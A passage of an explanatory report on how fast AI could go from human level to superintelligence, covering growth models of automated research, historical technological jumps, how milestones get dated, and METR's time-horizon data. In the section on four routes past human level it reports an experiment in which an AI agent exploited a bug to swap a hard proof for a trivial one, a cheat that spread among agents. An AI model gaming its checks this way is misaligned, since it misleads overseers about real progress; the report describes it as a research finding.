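Now suppose that AI does all the research. If *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

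(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*g*, where *g* = λ − β and *c* is a constant.

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^*g*, so the next doubling takes 2^(−*g*) times as long. Progress speeds up if *g* is positive, because the extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty, and slows down if *g* is negative, even though the AI workforce keeps growing. The table shows five doublings, the first of which takes six months. Together they make the software 32 times as good.

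| *g* | Length of each doubling, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 | 12 months |
| 0.2 | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | 23 months |
| 0 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| −0.2 | 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1, 10.4 | 40 months |

The curve has no jump in any of these cases. Whether it looks sudden depends on how often someone checks. Even when *g* is 1, an engineer who tested the software every day would see a smooth rise, while a politician briefed once a year would hear of a 32-fold leap. It also depends on how many doublings superintelligence takes. If it takes ten rather than five, the second five take almost a year when *g* is 0.2 but only 11 days when *g* is 1, which would count as sudden on almost any definition.

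When *g* is positive, the equation eventually makes *A* infinite. If *g* is 1, this takes 12 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinite result literally, and traces it to an assumption that improvements feed back instantly. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a better system before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and proves that *A* stays finite unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

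A minimum generation time slows growth considerably. If *g* is 1 but each doubling needs a new training run of at least three months, five doublings take 18 months instead of 12, and ten take 33 instead of 12. Ord thinks it quite plausible that growth will follow this general pattern, speeding up as AI takes over the research, settling at a fast but constant rate, and finally leveling off. He suggests that leading companies should have to report their generation times.

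A deeper weakness of the model is that *A* does not measure intelligence. Software that needs half as many chips lets a company run twice as many copies of the same AI, but no copy is cleverer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates efficiency (the research output from each unit of computing power on tasks that AI can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all). It objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If the objection is right, the takeoff could be slower than the model predicts, because a million more copies of a mediocre researcher might add little, or faster, because a single model with better research judgement might add more than the equation allows.

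### The dispute over computing power

People who disagree about takeoff often agree about what AI can do today. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk of catastrophe is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence, agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about matters such as how fast capability will arrive. For the growth model, the most important disagreement of this kind is whether a fixed supply of chips would hold back the research.

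Automating AI research would give leading companies far more researchers than the thousands of human researchers they now employ. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. On a test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's models.

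But all of those AI researchers would need chips for their experiments. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half waiting for results. An AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the project's speed.

More efficient software may not solve this problem. Suppose testing an idea takes a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run. A company can then run ten tests with the computing power of one full run. If better software halves the computing power a given model needs, but the company uses the saving to train a larger model, the tests have to grow too, and the same computing power is still enough for only ten. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu analysed in 2025, an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in this way.

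If small experiments are good enough, the limit is much looser. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and better AI might improve these predictions or choose experiments more carefully. But small experiments may not always be enough. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scale and relatively small ones at small scale, so a company that tested ideas only on small models could have underrated one of the most important inventions in the field. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

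Training also takes time. The longest runs now last three months or more, although developers can improve a model repeatedly after its main training. Data may limit AI research less than other fields, because an AI can change a program, run it and see whether it works, whereas in biology it might have to wait for cells to grow.

### Can AI take over all of the research?

The growth model starts when AI does everything. Until then, the remaining human work can hold up the rest. Suppose that AI does its share of the tasks 100 times as fast as people, and that people do the others one after another at the old speed:

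| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

If automated work takes almost no time, automating the first 50% of AI research only doubles its speed, while going from 98% to 99% raises the speed-up from 50 times to 100. Companies could therefore automate research at a steady rate and see most of the acceleration near the end. This is the best argument for a sudden takeoff without a sudden invention. It is also an argument against one, because a few tasks that are hard to automate, such as deciding which results to trust, could keep the speed-up below ten times for years.

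Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, built a model in 2023 that includes this period of partial automation. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, AI that speeds up research only slightly could be followed within a few years, rather than decades, by AI that replaces human researchers, under a wide range of assumptions. In many versions of the model, the world has already changed substantially by the time AI reaches full human level. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the gradual and rapid views may differ less than they appear to. The model's results support Christiano's expectation of early warning, though perhaps by only a few years.

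In 2026 Davidson and three economists studied a feedback loop that includes better chips as well as better software. They found that automating both fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Chan and colleagues cite this result but add that nobody has data on which tasks those will be. Davidson also co-wrote that paper, so neither paper independently supports the other.

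AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but coding is only part of the work. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, though newer systems are probably getting close.

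### What estimates of the returns show

Researchers usually report the ratio *r* = λ/β instead of the difference *g*; *r* is above 1 exactly when *g* is above 0. Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from past progress in three areas of AI research. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean progress speeds up after full automation.

Chan and colleagues turned these figures into a timetable. The central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so *g* is 0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate for how long software improvements take to halve the computing power needed for training. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

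The estimates of *r* are uncertain enough to reverse this conclusion. Their 90% ranges in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two include values at which progress slows down. If *r* is 0.73 and β is about 1, the same nine doublings take roughly eight years.

The value of λ is also questionable. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in Jones's model they get in each other's way. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. If λ is 1 and β is still 1.01, *g* is about zero and the acceleration disappears. If β is also lower, so that the ratio of λ to β stays the same, *g* is 0.28 and the nine doublings take 21 months.

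Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which misses work from neighbouring fields. The estimates also cover how efficiently models are trained, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they run. Most estimates also err in the other direction by leaving out improvements that developers make after the main training run. The data are therefore compatible with an explosion but too weak to show that one is likely.

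### Four routes past human level

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes four ways to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), and AI that improves AI is only one of them. All four could operate at once. They start from AI that matches the median person on most mental tasks. The paper's bar for superintelligence is very high, since the AI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

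| Route | How it works | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, larger models and more data | How much ability each increase buys |
| New methods | A different design or way of training | Breakthroughs are hard to predict |
| Groups of AIs | Many human-level systems share out the work, as people do in companies | How well very large groups would cooperate |
| Recursive improvement | AI helps to build better AI | Whether the gains explode or run out |

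Scaling is the only route with a past trend that forecasters can extend. Each year, the computing power that a given sum buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold and software efficiency grows 3-fold. Multiplying these gives roughly 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective" computing power. That increase does not necessarily make AI ten times as capable. If each step up in ability needs ten times the computing power, ability rises by one step a year.

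The group route could be fast, because the owner of one human-level AI can copy it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by taking chips away from other jobs, or within weeks by installing new ones. If large groups of copies worked well together, superintelligence could follow human-level AI quickly without any further scientific discovery, but more copies would add little if they mostly repeated each other's mistakes.

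Recursive improvement can take three forms. First, AI can write better code and design better chips. Second, it can produce proofs, tools and other material that later systems learn from, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it reached superhuman strength at chess by training on its own games. Third, AIs can specialise, which frees resources for larger groups and further specialisation. Only the first form requires AI to redesign AI, so outsiders who watch only for that could miss the other two.

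The paper describes several obstacles to these routes. Research tends to get harder as a field matures. For example, keeping chips improving at their traditional rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues think this may be only a minor obstacle, because copying AI researchers is much quicker than training human ones. They take the difficulty of grading superhuman work more seriously, because AI cannot improve reliably without a trustworthy measure of success. They describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial version, and the trick spread through the group, although some agents reported the cheating. A self-improving system with a flaw like this could record enormous progress without becoming more capable.

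Another possible obstacle is that AI learns from human concepts. According to the paper, a model trained only on science from before Newton probably could not arrive at general relativity. If superintelligence needs new concepts of that kind, it may have to test them in the physical world, and progress would then be only as fast as the experiments.

Genewein and colleagues give no probabilities and leave open how much each obstacle matters. They suggest perhaps expecting a series of transformative changes instead of one big change when human-level AI appears. A series of changes would still feel sudden if they came a few months apart.

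### What people outside the companies would see

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three views of the takeoff, and people would recognize the arrival differently under each. On the gradual view, people use each improvement before the next major one arrives, so they would see the effects for years, and growth of 20% a year would be hard to deny. They could still disagree about which system was the first to reach human level.

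If bottlenecks persist, a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligence. Disputes over whether human-level AI had arrived would last longest in this scenario, because for years systems would meet some definitions and fail others, and no unmistakable event would settle the question. This is also the scenario in which people are most likely to recognize the arrival in hindsight.

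If a rapid takeoff happened in public, the argument would last only months. But the acceleration could happen inside a company before the public had access to the new systems. Sarma and colleagues note that outsiders might then see little until the company released something. Suppose that *g* is 0.2 and the company publishes nothing for 23 months. Its engineers would see five doublings, none much shorter than the last, but the public would see a single 32-fold jump on release.

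Even with a clear definition, people would recognise this arrival late because they lacked the evidence. If the company had kept its test results, historians might later date the arrival to a particular month, although nobody outside the company knew about it at the time.

LeCun doubts that a secret lead could last, because breakthroughs spread quickly through the technology industry. This spread has limited AI companies' leads so far, but a short delay matters more when progress is faster. If software quality doubles every six months, a rival three months behind has software about 70% as good as the leader's, but if it doubles every half month, the leader's software is 64 times as good as the rival's. Even a leak within weeks could come too late for rivals to catch up or for a government to respond.

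Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider making companies report how much of their AI research is automated and how fast their software is improving. They find that existing rules either don't adequately cover the AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to report. Such reports could reveal an acceleration while it was happening, even if nobody agreed on what to call the result.

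People might not recognise a superintelligence even after its release. Genewein and colleagues say they certainly would not if they gave it only mundane tasks. Nobody can routinely test an AI against tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. People would have to give it open problems instead, and its superintelligence might be obvious only after it had solved some of them.

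## How earlier technologies and AI milestones arrived and were dated

Nobody has yet seen a takeoff, so people who argue about its speed often cite earlier technologies. The history of those technologies is evidence about both how often technologies improve suddenly and how long people take to agree that a change has happened.

### How often progress jumps

The best-known search for jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until 2020. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change, some from readers offered a reward and some from image searches for steep graphs. They pursued cases they could find data for and chose a measure for each, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

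AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its worked example, a measure was rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years of progress, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged that the earlier trend was clear and the new point plainly departed from it.

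| Size of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 (53%) |
| At least 100 years | 15 (39%) |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 12 (32%) |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that produced the jumps in the bottom row: an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a new kind of superconductor. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend.

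Explosives are the clearest case of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The atomic bomb of 1945 was around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress on the earlier trend, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about that trend.

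The same bomb did not make explosive energy cheaper, though. At 1920 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 2014 dollars. The same energy from an early nuclear weapon cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including a share of the development costs. The price data are thin, but they show no sign of a jump in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, and so find many small ones. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky about evolution rests on the same idea.

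The bomb's power is also poor support for Yudkowsky's comparison between self-improving AI and the first nuclear reactor. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that his comparison has nothing to do with that power. The bomb's enormous gain in power over chemical explosives seems to come from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not from the chain reaction.

Some jumps came out of steady progress. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Engineers improved both speed and range for the next 16 years. When Alcock and Brown flew across in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the record liner, a jump equal to some 350 years of progress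 at the earlier rate. Grace notes that anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted the similar jump that missiles made in 1957. AI could produce a jump in the same way. A fast but unreliable system completes no research projects alone, but once it becomes reliable enough, it might complete them at many times human speed.

A jump may also signal faster progress to come. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that somebody should check.

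### Problems with counting jumps

AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps, so its 32% is more like an upper limit than an average. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. He relied mainly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgement. AI Impacts pointed out in a reply that his list mixed broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms, and that a broad field has more chances to contain a jump.

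The answer also depends on how researchers extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing linearly or exponentially, that jump equals around 400 years of growth. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a fixed date, and on that curve the jump equals only 11 to 13 years of growth.

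Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes sudden gains look small in technologies that already improve quickly, such as AI. If AI's abilities double every four months on some scale, a ten-year jump requires 30 doublings at once, a billion-fold improvement. A 32-fold leap overnight would count as only 20 months. One commenter on Sempere's essay estimated that a secret project with 10,000 times the budget of the leading AI projects of the time would have put its owner slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess ratings or image recognition, but this doesn't rule out changes that most people would find shocking.

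Another commenter objected that almost anything looks continuous to anyone looking back with enough records. At the time, a few specialists may have watched a number rise for years without knowing what it meant. The commenter suggested asking instead whether progress in large ships looked continuous to the Aztecs.

### Chess and Go

Researchers can compare chess programs with people on one scale, the Elo rating. A beginner has a rating of around 800, and the highest rating any person had reached by 2020 was 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800, though the evidence for such early ratings is poor. In 2006, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851, the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings. Chess programs had taken about 49 years to go from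 beginner to superhuman level.

Most people nevertheless say computers surpassed humans at chess in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ points to 2½. One short match is weak evidence about which player is stronger. A computer that wins 25% of its games against a champion, draws 35% and loses 40% is about 50 Elo points weaker, but it would still win nearly one in four six-game matches. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives 2005 as the year when a program running on an ordinary computer passed human level. All these dates are defensible, and they span only nine years of a 49-year climb.

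Go programs took less time to get from beginner level to beating the best players, and the last stage went faster. They were better than human beginners by 1987 and passed the best players in 2017, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and then Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, three games to none.

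Grace's argument for 2017 uses a new version of AlphaGo, released that October, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke in May. If the May version would have won more than 11% of a long series against Ke, the October version would have won more than half. Grace does not treat the May win as proof that AlphaGo was stronger than Ke.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches beginner level | By 1957 | By 1987 |
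| Famous match | 1997 | 2016 |
| AI better than the best person | 2005 or 2006 | 2017 |
| Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years | More than 30 years |

The famous match and the more careful date are eight or nine years apart in chess but only a year apart in Go, where the programs were improving much faster by the end. This fits the earlier arithmetic about vague thresholds, since the possible arrival dates are closer together when AI crosses the disputed range faster. Progress was faster still in image recognition, where AI Impacts (2020) found that AI went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years.

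Chess and Go also have rules that decide who won, so nobody could deny that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, though people could still argue about whether it was the stronger player.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing described his test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Turing predicted that by around 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He also expected educated opinion to have changed so much by then that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

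Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, first tried a simpler version of the Turing test in which each interrogator talked to a single partner. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games when it had the best instructions, and real people in only 66%.

*Large language models pass the Turing test* (2025) used Turing's three-party design. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then chose which one was human. The researchers ran the experiment with students and again with paid online volunteers, nearly 500 people in all. They told some of the AIs to play a particular human character. An AI that nobody could distinguish from a person would be chosen as the human 50% of the time.

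| System | Chosen as the human, with a character to play | Chosen as the human, without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. The team also ran a 15-minute version, according to *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study's later publication in a journal.

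Even so, the date when AI passed the Turing test depends on the pass mark, and people could reasonably say 2014, 2023 or 2025. Turing's forecast implies that the machine must fool at least 30% of interrogators. In 2014 the organisers of a contest used that figure to declare the winner was a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled 33% of the judges. GPT-4 easily beat the same mark in 2023, although in the simpler test. In 2025 GPT-4.5 and LLaMa beat it even without a character to play, but they met the stricter standard of 50% only when they had one.

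The result did little to settle whether machines think. Some critics say such experiments have not followed Turing's instructions faithfully. Others accept the result but no longer think the test measures intelligence. Their change of mind may be the AI effect or a sensible response to how the AIs won. Interrogators in the 2023 experiment had judged mainly by style and by social and emotional traits. Bergen said the AIs in the 2025 experiment succeeded by making mistakes as a person would, and concluded that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Turing's forecast about language is still wrong. AI companies sell models with a "thinking" mode, but people who seriously claim that machines think can still expect others to disagree.

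*Artificial intelligence will come gradually*, an undated blog post, predicted that programs would pass the Turing test at a steadily rising rate rather than on a particular day, and that people would fully realise AI had arrived only in retrospect. Turing test scores since 2023 support the prediction about a rising pass rate.

### The Industrial Revolution

Historians usually date the start of Britain's Industrial Revolution to around 1760. French writers were using the name by the 1830s, and Friedrich Engels used it in 1845. The name became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject were published in 1884, more than 120 years after the conventional starting date.

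Economic historians still disagree about how sudden the Industrial Revolution was. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per head grew by about 1.6% a year in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts lowered the estimate to about 0.5%. Over thirty years, the higher rate raises incomes by about 61% and the lower one by about 16%. Rondo Cameron went further and called the term "Industrial Revolution" a misnomer. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied in 1992 that national averages hide radical changes in particular industries and regions, and in how people worked.

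A hypothetical economy shows how both sides can be right. Suppose one industry makes up 2% of output and grows by 10% a year, while everything else grows by 0.5%. The whole economy grows by only 0.7%, so a statistician would see almost nothing unusual. After thirty years the industry is about 17 times its original size and makes up almost a quarter of output, and the economy grows by 2.7%, even though no industry's growth rate has changed. Someone working in the fast industry would date the revolution to the beginning, while someone studying national income would date it decades later or deny that it had a clear start. People could disagree about AI in the same way if it transforms programming long before it transforms most other work.

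The Industrial Revolution is good evidence that people recognize large changes in hindsight. Most historians accept that a great change took place, and they date it to a period of decades. But it was named so late partly because nobody in 1760 was looking for an industrial revolution, whereas thousands of people are now watching for human-level AI.

### How a committee dates recessions

Recessions also begin without an obvious first day, but the United States has an accepted way of dating them. The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organisation, defines a recession as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Its members examine monthly figures such as employment, income, consumer spending and industrial production. They follow no fixed formula, and an extreme result on one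 criterion can make up for a weak one on another. The recession of 2020 lasted only two months, but the committee counted it because it was so deep and widespread.

The committee waits until it is confident that revised data will not change its verdict:

| Turning point | Date | Announcement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession begins | July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 months |
| Recession ends | March 1991 | December 1992 | 21 months |
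| Recession begins | March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 months |
| Recession ends | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 months |
| Recession begins | December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months |
| Recession ends | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 months |
| Recession begins | February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 months |
| Recession ends | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 months |

When the committee announced the 1990 recession, the economy had already been recovering for a month. Individual economists had often recognised these recessions much earlier, so the delay measures only how long the official verdict took.

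A similar committee could date human-level AI within a year or two if people accepted its authority, but it would have to choose what to measure, and AI researchers do not agree on that. Economists had decades of experience with recessions before they relied on this committee, and they can improve their methods with each new recession, whereas human-level AI will arrive only once.

### A technology that helps to develop itself

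The historical rate of jumps comes from technologies that humans developed. Sempere started from his figure of 10%, raised it to about 30% for AI based on his forecasting experience, and noted that such figures might hold only while humans do the research. AI Impacts considered whether AGI differs enough from other technologies to make a jump likely, and found the arguments uncompelling but "not decisively so".

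Ships are one precedent for growth along a hyperbola, the kind of curve that the model of self-improving AI produces when each doubling takes less time than the last. The Royal Navy's trend pointed to ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. Instead, the *Great Eastern* lost money for years and, on many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Unlike self-improving AI, ships don't design their successors, so the episode shows only that accelerating trends can hit a limit and is little evidence of where the limit for AI might be.

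People who fitted curves to past growth have predicted both too much and too little. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, who thinks growth always levels off, expected internet use to stop rising at around 72%, but it is now about 92% in the United States. Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest on beliefs about history that evidence may never settle. That is too pessimistic about the speed of AI, because researchers can measure whether its doubling times are getting shorter.

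The evidence about dating is more useful, because it concerns how people reach agreement, and self-improving AI may not help them agree any faster. But a delay would matter much more. If AI went from human-level to superintelligent in less than a year, a committee that took 12 months, as the NBER's did with the recession of 2007, would announce the arrival of human-level AI after superintelligence already existed.

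## What measurements of AI capability show about jumps and acceleration

A committee that dated the arrival of human-level AI would need regular figures, like those on jobs and incomes that the NBER uses to date recessions. Researchers now publish several such series for AI, and most of them show faster progress in 2026 than in earlier years. They show much less clearly whether AI improved in a jump, and they mainly cover tasks that a computer can score.

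### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one slow attempt than an ordinary average. For times of one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), while the ordinary average is two hours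 and twenty minutes.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks, which typically had about four human attempts each. METR had no valid human completion time for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

Each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people *t* minutes, then

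ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*).

α is higher for more capable models, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 3 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 32 minutes. At 80% success, the left side is about 1.39, and the same model's horizon is six and a half minutes.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an AI can work alone, as people often assume. On tasks they complete, AI agents are usually several times faster than people. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

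### From one hour to 27

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time for the time horizon of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 each year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about ten.

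| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Best model in March 2025 | – | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models in November 2026 | – | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

The rise from one hour to 27 in twenty months is a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's latest figure. But the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so the table isn't a single continuous series.

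The step between the two Claude models from Anthropic looks like a jump, because the time horizon more than doubled in two and a half months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true change could have been anywhere from almost nothing to thirteen-fold. Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had few very long tasks, that experts had often guessed how long these took, and that the test was nearly saturated. METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few long tasks, METR could have missed a real jump or recorded one that never happened.

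The trend is more trustworthy than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If everybody METR hired took twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

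Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models covered most of that easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, which suggests that the chart exaggerates progress in those years and that progress has since accelerated more than the doubling times imply.

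METR also tested whether its data up to March 2025 followed a hyperbola, the curve the growth model predicts for an explosion, and found that an exponential fitted much better. The doubling time has since fallen, but one switch to a faster rate doesn't establish that it will keep falling.

### Real work is messier

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. METR gives several reasons for caution. The people who do its tasks start with no background, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new recruit two hours, and an experienced employee might need far less time. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that a computer can't mark. AI does worse on messier tasks, and its scores drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running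 automatic checks.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can improve AI quickly in those fields because a computer can check the answers, which allows reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct ones. The fourth measure, in which models had no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data to be conclusive.

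METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but with very different time horizons. If the time horizon in one field is 100 times as long as in another, and both double every 3.6 months, the second field is two years behind. If both double every seven months, it is nearly four years behind. People who date human-level AI by the stronger field would put its arrival that much earlier than people who date it by the weaker one.

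The delay could be longer if messy work also improves more slowly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with figures OpenAI and Google had published on AI's performance on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons he inferred for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

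Naam calculated his benchmark horizons from an index of many tests rather than from METR's runs, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. An 80% standard is also hard to meet on real assignments, because even a perfect system would fail it if more than a fifth of them were impossible as written. But METR's findings on messy tasks also suggest a gap, so a 27-hour time horizon is poor evidence that AI can do three days of an employee's work.

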